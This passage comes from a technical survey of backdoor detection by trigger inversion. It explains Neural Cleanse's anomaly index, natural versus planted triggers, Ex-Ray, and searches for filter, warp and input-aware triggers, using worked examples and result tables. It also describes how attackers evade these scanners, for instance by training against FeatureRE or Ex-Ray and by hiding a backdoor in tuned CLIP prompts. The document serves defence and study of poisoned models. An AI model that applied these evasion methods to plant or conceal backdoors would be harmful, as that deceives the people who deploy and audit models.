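With w = 0.2 and q = 0.01, the search has a 71 per cent chance of reaching the basin within 100 steps. If w and q are both a tenth as large, the chance is 11 per cent. Real searches probably do worse than this model predicts, because gradient descent often settles at a local optimum outside the basin.

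A narrower basin also makes it harder to keep the steps short enough. If the loss rises by 1 over the distance r from the trigger to the edge of its basin, the average slope is 1/r. Plain gradient descent moves by the step size times the slope, so a typical step is shorter than r only if the step size is below r². This limit is 0.25 for r = 0.5 and 0.01 for r = 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the search moves 25 times more slowly over the gentle slopes outside the basin than it would with 0.25. With Adam, the limit shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to r.

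### Convergence near the trigger

For the last stretch of the search, Zhu and colleagues rely on a result from optimisation theory. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, study functions f with a minimum value f* that satisfy

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*)

at every point x, for some fixed μ above zero. Here ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the gradient, or the steepness of f at x. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires the function to be steep wherever it is far above its minimum, so the only level places are at the minimum itself. The function need not be a smooth bowl. For example, x² + 3 sin² x has wavy sides and still satisfies the condition.

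The result also requires a limit L on how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. With a step size of 1/L, each step lowers the function by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). The condition implies that this decrease is at least μ/L times the remaining gap, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − μ/L)ᵏ times its starting value. The gap is therefore guaranteed to shrink to a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps if μ/L is 0.1, and within about 230 steps if μ/L is 0.01.

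Zhu and colleagues use a version of this theorem that allows a size penalty such as the L1 norm. They conclude that the search converges faster when the Lipschitz constant near the trigger is lower. Since other research has linked low Lipschitz constants to robust networks, they infer that gradient descent should find tolerant triggers easily.

That inference has several gaps. The local Lipschitz constant defined elsewhere in the paper limits how fast the model's output changes near an input, whereas L limits how fast the gradient changes. The two can be very different. The line 100x is steep, but its gradient never changes, so L is 0. The ripple 0.001·sin(1000x) never has a slope above 1, but its L is 1,000.

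A narrow basin need not slow convergence either. Halving a function's width multiplies both μ and L by four, so the guaranteed number of steps stays the same. The permitted step size, 1/L, falls to a quarter of its previous value, which agrees with the r² limit above. Convergence slows if the basin gets steeper while its surroundings stay as gentle as before, because L rises and μ does not. This may well happen around a narrow trigger, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

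The condition also fails for most deep networks taken as a whole because, as Karimi and colleagues point out, their loss surfaces typically have flat points above the minimum. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that very wide networks satisfy a variant of the condition over most of the space of weights. But trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. If the condition held everywhere for that search, every run would approach the lowest possible loss and none could get stuck at a worse patch. At best, the condition holds only near the trigger.

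The link between the Lipschitz constant and the effective radius is also incomplete. Suppose the target class leads the next class by 0.9 on a triggered picture, and that lead can shrink by at most K per unit of change. The label then cannot switch within a distance of 0.9/K, so a small K guarantees a large radius. But the radius can also be large when K is large, since the steepest direction may not lead to another class. Zhu and colleagues show that gradient shaping raises the local Lipschitz constant, but concede that deriving its effect on the radius directly is difficult. The support for the claim that the radius matters therefore comes more from their experiments than from their theorems.

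### Why ordinary training produces tolerant triggers

Ordinary data poisoning doesn't train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The training set usually contains no pictures with an imperfect trigger and a correct label, so the loss doesn't penalise the model for responding to patterns that only resemble the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues add that most triggers are simple shapes, which are easier to learn than the classes themselves. They compared the trigger effective radius with the radius for the ordinary task, which is the amount of change needed to make the model misclassify a clean picture. In models poisoned by the *BadNets* method, the trigger's radius was always much larger, so the backdoor tolerated more noise than ordinary classification did.

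Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, mapped this tolerance. They planted a single 3 × 3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and ran the search many times from different random starts. The recovered triggers formed a continuous region in the space of all 3 × 3 patterns, and many had a higher ASR than the original. The search can therefore find a working trigger easily, but any one run is unlikely to return the planted one.

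Attackers often want a trigger to tolerate small changes, because it may have to survive resizing or image compression. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) formally assumes that most small random changes to a triggered picture leave its label unchanged. This is weaker than requiring a large effective radius, which depends on the most damaging change. If the decision boundary is flat, a random change to 48 numbers typically moves the picture towards or away from it by only about a seventh of the change's length. A trigger can therefore survive random noise several times larger than its effective radius, and an attacker can shrink the radius without making the trigger useless in practice.

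Tolerance may also make backdoors easier to detect by methods that don't use gradients. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, treat a task as a probability distribution over inputs and labels. They define the backdoor distance as the largest difference between an event's probability under the honest task and its probability under the backdoored task. The distance ranges from 0 for identical tasks to 1 for tasks whose distributions don't overlap.

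The distance grows with the share of inputs that the trigger diverts. Suppose triggered pictures almost never occur naturally, and the attacker adds one for every ten pictures that the trigger can divert. The distance is then about 0.08 if the trigger works on 90 per cent of inputs, and about 0.002 if it works on 2 per cent. In experiments on four datasets with six detection methods, Tang and colleagues found that backdoors with a smaller distance were harder to detect.

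Reese and colleagues extend the theory to triggers that still work after slight changes, arguing without a derivation that this tolerance enlarges the set of inputs the backdoor affects. The theory is not independent support for the work on effective radius, because several of the same researchers worked on both. It also concerns how different two tasks are, so it does not establish whether gradient descent can find the input that separates them.

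*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) plots the loss around a planted trigger sentence in text-classification models that learned the backdoor through ordinary, very light or very intensive training. After ordinary training, the loss sloped down towards the trigger and was about 0.6 there. After light training, the loss still sloped towards the trigger but was about 5.0 there, so a search could reach the trigger and still reject it. Intensive training removed most of the slope over a large area around the trigger, so gradient descent had little to follow.

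## How to tell a planted trigger from a pattern any model would yield

Trigger inversion returns a patch for every class, even in a clean model, so the recipient needs a rule for deciding which patches are suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse compares the patch sizes of classes within the same model rather than using a fixed pixel threshold, because the patch size an ordinary class needs varies with the task and the image size.

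### The anomaly index

Wang and colleagues find the median patch size and calculate how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. They multiply it by 1.4826 to estimate the standard deviation, assuming the sizes follow a normal distribution. (Half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle, and 1/0.6745 is about 1.4826.) The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its patch size from the median, divided by this estimate. The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median, since an unusually large patch is no sign of a backdoor.

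Suppose the search on a ten-class model returns masks of size 15, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 90 and 96. The median is 79. The distances from it are 64, 17, 9, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 11 and 17, and their median is 7.5, which gives a scaled deviation of 11.1. The smallest mask has an index of 64/11.1, or 5.8, so the test flags its class. The next smallest has an index of only 1.5.

The standard deviation would work less well, because the suspicious class's small mask inflates it. It is about 10 for the other nine masks but about 23 for all ten, which puts the small mask only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean.

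If the smallest mask had a size of 60 instead of 15, the median and the scaled deviation would stay the same, but its index would fall to 1.7 and the test would miss the backdoor. In this model, the test flags no mask larger than about 57, however reliably the trigger works.

In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had an index below 2. The test flagged only the true target class in four of the backdoored models. In the other two, it also flagged ordinary classes, one in the Trojan Square model and 23 in the YouTube Face model.

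About 95 per cent of ordinary values have an index of 2 or less. Wang and colleagues mistake this for the probability that a value above 2 is an outlier. If patch sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3 per cent of ordinary classes would fall far enough below the median to have an index above 2 by chance. That is 29 of the 1,283 classes in the YouTube Face model, so 23 false flags are no surprise. The clean version of that model had none, though, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. On the same assumption, a clean model with ten classes has about a one in five chance of raising a false alarm.

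### Few classes, or uneven ones

The test can't work with two classes. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so each class has an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. The index is erratic with three classes. For mask sizes of 75, 80 and 81, the smallest has an index of 3.4 only because the other two are close together.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) tests each class separately. For each clean picture in a class, the method finds the smallest change that makes the model give another label, then applies that change to the other pictures in the class. It repeats this from new random starts until no further pictures change label. The average share of pictures that change label is the expected transferability. In a two-class model, a value above one half marks the other class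 as a backdoor target.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. Take two random pictures of the same class. Let p be the probability that each picture's change also works on the other, and q the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the change works in one direction only, and both directions are equally likely. The expected transferability is then

p + ½(1 − p − q) = ½ + ½(p − q),

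which exceeds one half exactly when p is larger than q. If changes work both ways for 10 per cent of pairs and neither way for 70 per cent, the value is 0.2. In an ordinary classifier q tends to be large, because a change that fools many pictures usually has to be much bigger than one that fools a single picture. A planted trigger is a small change that works on nearly all of them. The threshold needs no other classes for comparison, but it could still fail for an ordinary class whose pictures happen to share an easy weakness.

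More classes do not help if they differ greatly in how easily the model recognises them. Suppose the ten masks are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 80, 95, 110, 125 and 140. The scaled deviation is 48.2, and the index of the smallest mask is 1.3. Even a mask of size zero would reach only 1.6. Conversely, a single class that is naturally easy to imitate sets off a false alarm in a clean model.

How often Neural Cleanse clears a clean model depends on the data. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) trained ten clean models on each of three datasets and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each model. It cleared the model in 72 per cent of runs on CIFAR-10 and 62 per cent on traffic signs, but in only 10 per cent on a 40-class selection from TinyImageNet.

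One way to tell a planted trigger from a natural pattern relies on the target class having two sources of strength, the trigger and its own natural features, while other classes have only their natural features. The method first finds the internal features by which the model recognises clean pictures of a class, then searches for a trigger with a penalty on patches that produce similar features. In a simple linear classifier, where each class's weights are a sum of its training examples, a search restricted to directions at right angles to the clean examples finds nothing for an ordinary class, but still finds the trigger's contribution for the target class.

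The separation is less clear in real networks. With the penalty, Neural Cleanse cleared 28 per cent of runs on TinyImageNet, 74 per cent on traffic signs and 70 per cent on CIFAR-10, so false alarms remained common. The penalty helped more with finding backdoors. On traffic-sign models with a faint blended pattern as the trigger, it raised the detection rate from 54 to 90 per cent. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the same idea to language models.

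### Natural triggers

Some false alarms occur because the search finds a real feature that distinguishes two classes. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet model that labels 78 per cent of hummingbirds as juncos when a patch of 25 × 25 pixels is added. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. In one clean TrojAI model, two classes of traffic sign are blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the centre, and the search returns a patch that looks like the target class's symbol. Size alone is not enough to distinguish these natural triggers from planted ones.

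Planted triggers can also be large, which makes them harder to tell from patterns that clean models yield. In the second TrojAI round, the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. A scanner that accepts patches of up to 3,200 pixels will find more of the planted triggers, but with that limit ABS also flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports the broadest search for natural triggers, which found at least one in each of 56 downloaded, normally trained models and 315 in all. Neural Cleanse found 24 of these and ABS found 53. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made the model assign 93.8 per cent of the 50,000 validation pictures to a single class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the rating of 90 per cent of test reviews.

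The total includes some weak cases. One type of trigger replaces half of the picture with part of a picture from another class, and the researchers find its success unsurprising. The small patches are more convincing, because they had an average ASR of 88 per cent on 20 CIFAR-10 models, and never less than 75 per cent. The triggers appear to work mainly because of the training data. Those that the researchers built to work on three CIFAR-10 models mostly diverted more than 70 per cent of pictures in other models trained on the same data, even those with a different architecture.

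Reese and colleagues studied clean models that detectors got wrong. In each of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, they took every team's best detector and found the clean models that at most half of these detectors judged correctly. These made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models in nine rounds and 1 to 3 per cent in the other three.

They then compared the settings of the misjudged models with those of 10,000 random selections of clean models. The misjudged models tended to have been trained more strongly against adversarial examples, a method TrojAI's test teams had introduced partly to suppress natural triggers. In the fifth round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in use. Neither pattern held in every round.

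A further experiment searched the traffic-sign models of round 11 for patches of several sizes, five times per model from different random starts. Large patches caused many pictures to be misclassified in clean and backdoored models alike. Only the small patches on the sign itself resembled the planted triggers. Of those that shared neither a source nor a target class with a planted trigger, none had an attack success rate above 80 per cent, while the planted triggers worked nearly every time.

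Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack from natural ones, and that natural triggers did not distort the programme's scores. The second conclusion rests on little evidence, since only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was misclassified by most detectors. The 80 per cent figure is also not a general ceiling, since the figure on ImageNet was 93.8 per cent.

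### Is a flagged natural trigger an error?

Wang and colleagues see little harm in having wrongly flagged 23 classes. Those classes are easier to attack than the rest, so the flag is a useful warning, and the user can repair them along with the true target. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* goes further and defines a backdoor vulnerability regardless of its origin, as one would define a flaw in ordinary software. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) also treats natural triggers as faults to repair, after finding some with attack success rates of 74 to 90 per cent in clean models for digits, traffic signs and faces.

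Liu and colleagues disagree. They argue that any model that tells hummingbirds from juncos may have such a weakness, and that its maker should not be blamed for it. They want backdoor scanners to meet the standard of virus scanners, which must have a low rate of false warnings. The distinction also matters to users, who can keep a model with natural triggers and take precautions, but should not use one that somebody has sabotaged.

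A natural trigger is a real danger to whoever deploys the model, and an attacker may be able to find it without access to that model by searching another one trained on the same data. But it is not evidence of tampering, so a scanner that flags the model as tampered with because of it is wrong. A scanner would serve its users better by reporting the weakness and the suspicion of tampering separately.

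There may be no general way to tell a planted trigger from a natural pattern. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur in it naturally. Every detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about how planted triggers differ, such as Neural Cleanse's assumption that they are smaller.

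### Comparing features with Ex-Ray

Ex-Ray takes a trigger found by another scanner, such as ABS, and decides whether to dismiss it as natural. It assumes that a planted trigger consists of features mostly unrelated to the difference between the two classes.

The simplest approach would be to check whether the trigger makes the model's activations resemble those for the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this on two TrojAI models, and it pointed the wrong way. The planted trigger brought the activations within a distance of 0.59 of the target class's, while the natural one left them at 0.74. Most activations have no bearing on the choice between the two classes, so Ex-Ray first looks for those that do:

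1. It takes clean pictures of the source and target classes and records their activations at a late layer.
2. By gradient descent, it finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations it can swap between a source picture and a target picture so that the model's answers swap too. The result is a feature mask, M₁, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron.
3. It repeats the search with source pictures and the same pictures carrying the trigger, which gives a second mask, M₂.
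4. It adds up the smaller of the two mask values at each neuron. If this overlap exceeds a set fraction of the smaller mask's total, it classes the trigger as natural.
5. If the overlap is too small, it tries each mask in the other's place. If both still swap the answers for more than 80 per cent of pictures, the trigger also counts as natural.

For example, suppose a layer has five neurons and M₁ is (1, 0.5, 0, 1, 0). If M₂ is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the overlap is 1.5 and the smaller total is 2, so the ratio is 0.75. If M₂ is (0, 0.5, 1, 0, 1), the overlap is 0.5 and the smaller total is 2.5, so the ratio is 0.2, which suggests a planted trigger. Ex-Ray labels a model clean if it dismisses every trigger that the scanner found.

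The swap has to work in both directions because a source picture can be turned into a target picture either by adding features of the target class or by suppressing features of the source class. A one-way search may find added features for one mask and suppressed features for the other. In one clean model, the one-way masks shared only one neuron even though the trigger was natural, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily.

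The table gives results for models with polygon triggers. The last column shows the accuracy of a scanner that calls every model clean.

| Scanner and TrojAI round | False alarms, without → with Ex-Ray | Backdoors found, without → with Ex-Ray | Accuracy, without → with Ex-Ray | Accuracy if all called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 71% → 88% | 67% |
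| ABS, round 3 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 70% → 87% | 67% |
| ABS, round 4 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 44% → 86% | 78% |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 332 → 73 of 552 | 180 → 127 of 276 | 48% → 73% | 67% |

Liu and colleagues report that Ex-Ray raises the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percentage points across all their tests, including some with colour filters as triggers, and that of Neural Cleanse by 25 points. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers had set ABS to accept large patches so that it would miss few backdoors, which produced many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove. Clean models also outnumber backdoored ones, so a scanner can be fairly accurate while flagging few models. Neural Cleanse with Ex-Ray is only 6 points more accurate than a scanner that calls every model clean, and it finds fewer than half of the backdoors.

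AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of clean models, also rose, from 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 on the hidden test models of rounds 2, 3 and 4 to about 0.90 in each round. The extra analysis took 95 seconds per model, compared with 337 seconds for ABS itself.

Ex-Ray's errors follow from its assumption. In one backdoored model, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural. In a clean model with two almost identical signs, a patch that resembled neither sign changed the label, so Ex-Ray classified it as planted. An attacker can also train the model so that pictures with the trigger produce activations like those of the target class. In one test, this raised the share of clean models that Ex-Ray wrongly flagged to 65 per cent, but it also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy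 on clean pictures from 89 to 82 per cent.

Ex-Ray does not rely on trigger size, so it can also help with large triggers. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) made this the method's main purpose. In the earlier tests, five CIFAR-10 models had a backdoor that responded to a combination of ordinary objects. ABS with a generous size limit flagged all five, but also all 20 clean models. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to four and kept all five detections.

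### Checks an operator can add

The quickest check is to measure the recovered trigger's ASR on held-out pictures, especially if the search used very few pictures. Liu and colleagues saw the highest rate of false alarms in round 4, where they had two to five clean pictures instead of ten to twenty. The held-out set also needs to be reasonably large. If a patch diverts five pictures out of five, its true ASR could still be as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 20 out of 20, the lower limit is 86 per cent. This check removes accidental patterns, but a natural trigger can pass it easily.

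The operator can also try a plain black patch of the same shape in the same place. In the round 11 experiment, black patches on the sign sometimes changed the label, presumably by hiding part of the sign. If the black patch works as well as the recovered one, the recovered patch's pattern adds nothing to its effect.

Repeating the inversion from different random starting values shows whether the verdict depends on them. The operator should decide in advance how to combine the runs, for instance by taking each class's median patch size over five of them. Stopping at the first alarm makes false alarms far more likely. If a clean model produces an alarm in 28 per cent of runs, as on CIFAR-10, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in five runs is 81 per cent. A pattern that recurs from many starts is a stable property of the model, but natural triggers can also recur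 this way.

Testing the pattern on a clean model for the same task gives more direct evidence of its origin. If it works there too, it probably comes from the data that both models learned from. If it fails, it is more likely to have been planted, but natural triggers don't always transfer between models. The triggers that mostly kept an ASR above 70 per cent on other CIFAR-10 models were built on three models at once, so a trigger recovered from a single model may transfer less well.

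The clean model used for this check can be smaller and less accurate than the suspect one, provided that the attacker did not influence its training data. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects to methods that need clean models for comparison, since anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead. That is true if the clean model is good enough to replace the suspect one.

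## How to search for triggers that are not small patches

The searches described so far look for a small patch that is the same on every picture. An attacker who expects such a search can choose another kind of trigger, and the search may then find no small patch that stands out.

### Where the patch objective stops fitting

The basic search replaces a picture x with (1 − m)·x + m·Δ and minimises the loss for the candidate class plus λ·|m|. Different triggers conflict with different parts of this objective.

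A blended trigger is a faint image, such as a cartoon cat, mixed into the whole picture. The formula can describe it exactly, for example with a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel, but the size term is poorly suited to it. On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture, that mask has an L1 norm of 205, compared with 16 for an opaque 4 × 4 patch, so the planted trigger may not stand out as small.

Blending often fails to hide the backdoor, probably because the model also responds to a small, strong piece of the pattern. *BEAGLE* tested the ABS scanner on equal numbers of clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models. ABS classified 85 per cent of the models correctly when the trigger was a blended image, but only 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when it was a faint pattern of waves.

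A colour filter, like those in photo apps, recalculates every pixel from its old value. The size term heavily penalises changing every pixel, and many filters cannot be reproduced by a mask and pattern at all. Suppose the same pixel has the value 0.2 in one photograph and 0.6 in another. The mask and pattern multiply the difference between the two values by 1 − m, so they can shrink it but never enlarge it. They therefore cannot reproduce a filter that increases contrast, which might change the values to 0.1 and 0.7.

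WaNet warps the image slightly, so that each pixel takes its new value from a nearby point. A plain blue sky doesn't change, but at a sharp edge between black (0) and white (1), a half-pixel shift can change a value by 0.5. The changes therefore follow the outlines in each image, where people hardly notice them, and no fixed pattern Δ can reproduce them. The basic search still returns a patch for such a model. In one ImageNet example in *BEAGLE*, the patch was so large that it looked no different from the large natural features that work as triggers in any model, so Neural Cleanse judged the model clean.

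An attacker can make a trigger input-aware by using a second network to compute a new pattern for each picture. Each pattern might fit the formula individually, but the search minimises the loss over all the clean pictures with one shared mask and pattern, and a single pattern that works for all of them may not exist.

The table shows how much the choice of form matters. For each attack, *BEAGLE* tested each scanner on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models and measured the share it judged correctly. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

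| Scanner | Patch, any source class | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch setting | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter setting | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Scanners built by BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

With its filter setting, ABS searches for the coefficients of a linear change to the colours. This suits the Nashville filter, which changes the values in one colour channel, but not the Toaster filter. Operators often try one setting after another and flag the model if any of them finds a trigger, but this works only if one of the settings fits the attacker's trigger.

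BEAGLE learns the form of a trigger from attacks that have already been detected. It takes a few pictures that carry triggers, separates each into a clean picture and a trigger, and groups similar triggers. It then measures how their size, position and other properties vary, and builds a penalty from that variation. For TrojAI's polygon triggers, the penalty applies only to mask sizes below 1,033 or above 1,600, so the search is no longer pushed toward the smallest patch. For filters and warps, BEAGLE replaces the mask with a formula that computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the 3 × 3 block of pixels centered on the old one, plus a constant.

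Each scanner in the last row was trained using three backdoored models that were not in the test. A recipient can use such a scanner without having seen an attack, but only if someone has already caught an attack of the same kind.

### FeatureRE: looking for a plane in feature space

A trigger that changes every picture differently may still have the same effect inside the model. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) planted six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 models and examined the 3 per cent of neurons in a late layer that mattered most to the backdoor. The combined activation of these neurons was similar for most triggered pictures, whatever they showed, but not for clean ones.

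FeatureRE searches for a change to the picture together with the set of neuron values that the change leads to. In this set, some neurons in a layer have fixed values and the others can take any value. In a layer with three neurons, for example, fixing the third at 5 leaves a flat plane of points. FeatureRE's developers call the corresponding set in a larger layer a hyperplane.

FeatureRE splits the model into a part A, which turns a picture into activations, and a part B, which turns activations into class scores. It trains a network F that alters pictures, along with a mask m over the neurons, to minimise

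loss(candidate class, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·t)).

Here t is the average activation of the masked neurons over the altered pictures F(x). The search takes the activations of a clean picture, replaces a few of them with values typical of altered pictures, and checks whether the model then predicts the candidate class. Since F is a neural network, it can learn to imitate a filter or a warp.

The search constrains F and m in three ways. The altered picture must stay close to the original, and the mask may cover at most 5 per cent of the layer. The masked activations must also vary little from one altered picture to the next, which is the hyperplane condition. A neuron with the values 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 on three altered pictures satisfies this condition, but one with the values 1, 5 and 9 does not, even though both average 5. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if overwriting the activations makes the network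 classify more than 80 per cent of a source class's pictures as the candidate class.

With ten clean pictures per class, FeatureRE classified 93 per cent of models correctly on average. Its accuracy was 98 per cent for patches and between 90 and 95 per cent for filters, warps and input-aware triggers. K-Arm's accuracy was 100 per cent on the same patches but only 50 to 75 per cent on the other triggers. These percentages come from groups of only 20 or 40 models.

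The method assumes that the model processes the trigger separately from the rest of the picture, but an attacker who controls the training can discourage this separation. Wang, Mei and colleagues did so by adding a term to the training loss, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65 per cent. The attack also reduced the model's accuracy on clean pictures to 87.4 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for an ordinary backdoored model, but a recipient who doesn't know how accurate the model should be might not notice.

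### UNICORN: learning where the trigger is small

*UNICORN*, by largely the same researchers, keeps the mask and pattern but no longer applies them to pixels. This could help with triggers like the wave pattern that ABS missed, which changes nearly every pixel. A picture can also be written as a list of wave strengths, one for each frequency and direction. The wave pattern changes only a few numbers in that list, so the trigger is small in that form.

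UNICORN doesn't know in advance which representation will make the trigger small, so it learns one. A network P translates the picture into a new representation, a second network Q translates it back, and the search applies the mask and pattern in between:

x' = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·Δ).

If P and Q leave the picture as it is, this is the basic search. Gradient descent adjusts both networks, the mask and the pattern to lower the candidate class's loss, with penalties that enforce four conditions:

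- Q must undo P, so that Q(P(x)) is close to x.
- The mask may cover at most 10 per cent of the new representation.
- The altered picture must look like the original, according to a standard measure of visual similarity.
- The activations that the trigger affects must determine the answer by themselves.

To check the last condition, the search combines those activations from one altered picture with the remaining activations from a different picture, and tests whether the model still predicts the candidate class. This condition is similar to FeatureRE's assumption. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, the recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 94 per cent when the search included this condition and 65 per cent when it did not.

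UNICORN's recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.60 per cent across eight attacks and eleven combinations of dataset and architecture. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse did nearly as well on patches, blended images and waves, with an ASR of about 90 per cent. Its ASR was only 64 to 74 per cent for filters and 62 per cent for WaNet, while UNICORN's stayed above 94 per cent.

A high ASR alone is weak evidence of a backdoor here, because a search with this much freedom might also find a trigger with a high ASR in a clean model. A more useful test is how well a method distinguishes 20 backdoored models from 20 clean ones. UNICORN classified 95 per cent of the models correctly for pixel triggers, 97.5 per cent for filters and 92.5 per cent for WaNet, and wrongly flagged one clean model in each case. Neural Cleanse matched its accuracy on pixel triggers, but classified only 52.5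 per cent correctly for filters and 67.5 per cent for WaNet.

### BTI-DBF: starting from the features that clean pictures need

FeatureRE and UNICORN have to guess the trigger and the neurons that respond to it together, for each candidate class. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, first use the recipient's labelled clean pictures to find the features the model needs for ordinary classification. A backdoor should rely on the other features.

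Their method, BTI-DBF, works in two steps. With A and B as before, it first looks for a mask m over the features that minimises

loss(true class, B(m·A(x))) − loss(true class, B((1 − m)·A(x))).

The model should classify clean pictures correctly from the features the mask keeps, and fail with the rest. BTI-DBF then fixes this mask and trains a network G that alters pictures so as to minimise

‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖,

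subject to a limit on how much G may change the picture. The first norm measures the change in the features that ordinary classification needs, and the second measures the change in the others. An alteration that changes the first group by 0.5 and the second by 3 scores −2.5, which is better than the −1 of an alteration that changes them by 2 and 3.

Neither formula contains a candidate class, so this search doesn't need a loop over classes. The operator passes the altered pictures through the model and takes the most common prediction as the target class. On CIFAR-10 the search took about a minute, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN took.

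Xu and colleagues trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each attack and ran every search five times on each model. The table gives the share of runs that identified the correct target class. Random guessing among the ten classes would be correct 10 per cent of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
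| WaNet | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware pattern | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Reduced colour depth | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Without the first step, the search identified the correct class in only 24 per cent of runs for WaNet and 42 per cent for blended images.

FeatureRE does far worse here than in its own paper, where it correctly classified 93 per cent of models as backdoored or clean for WaNet and 95 per cent for input-aware triggers. Those figures don't measure whether it names the right class. But a method that flags the right models should not usually name the wrong class, so the two teams' models or settings probably differed in ways that affected the results. I would test the method on a few known cases before relying on either paper's figures for a new kind of model.

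Every model compared here had a backdoor, so the comparison does not measure false alarms. BTI-DBF would also return altered pictures for a clean model, and the operator would need to know how often clean models give most of those pictures the same label.

Later papers found weaknesses in both steps. *BAN* (2024) points out that the first formula doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the mask can fill up with ones. The second step then has no features left to change, and the best G does nothing. A modified first step fixed this in BAN's tests. The second step can also fail to recover the planted trigger. *REFINE* (2025) shows an example in which BTI-DBF recovers a patch well but returns something very different from a planted blended image. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a faint trigger pattern that covers the whole picture. The model assigned BTI-DBF's altered pictures about evenly to all classes,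 so no target stood out. This may be because such a pattern overlaps with the ordinary content everywhere, which makes the two hard to separate.

### Models that combine images and text

In a model that answers questions about pictures, an attacker can split the trigger between the picture and the question, so that the backdoor activates only when both parts are present. A search that changes only the picture or only the question cannot activate it. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) optimises both parts together, which raised the AUC for detecting such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

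CLIP, a widely used image–text model, has one encoder for pictures and another for text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class in a shared feature space. A company can adapt CLIP to its own classes by prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small additional network to adjust the descriptions to each picture.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a service provider that does the tuning for a customer and plants a backdoor in the small network. The trigger can be an invisible change to the whole picture. It barely changes the picture's features, but it makes the small network shift the target class's description. The encoders are untouched, so methods that look for damage in them find nothing. Searches that favour sparse triggers tend to push a few pixels to extreme values instead of spreading a faint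 change over all of them.

CLIP-Inspector therefore has no mask and no size term. For each candidate class c, it looks for a single change δ that maximises the average of

score of c on x + δ − highest score of any other class on x + δ,

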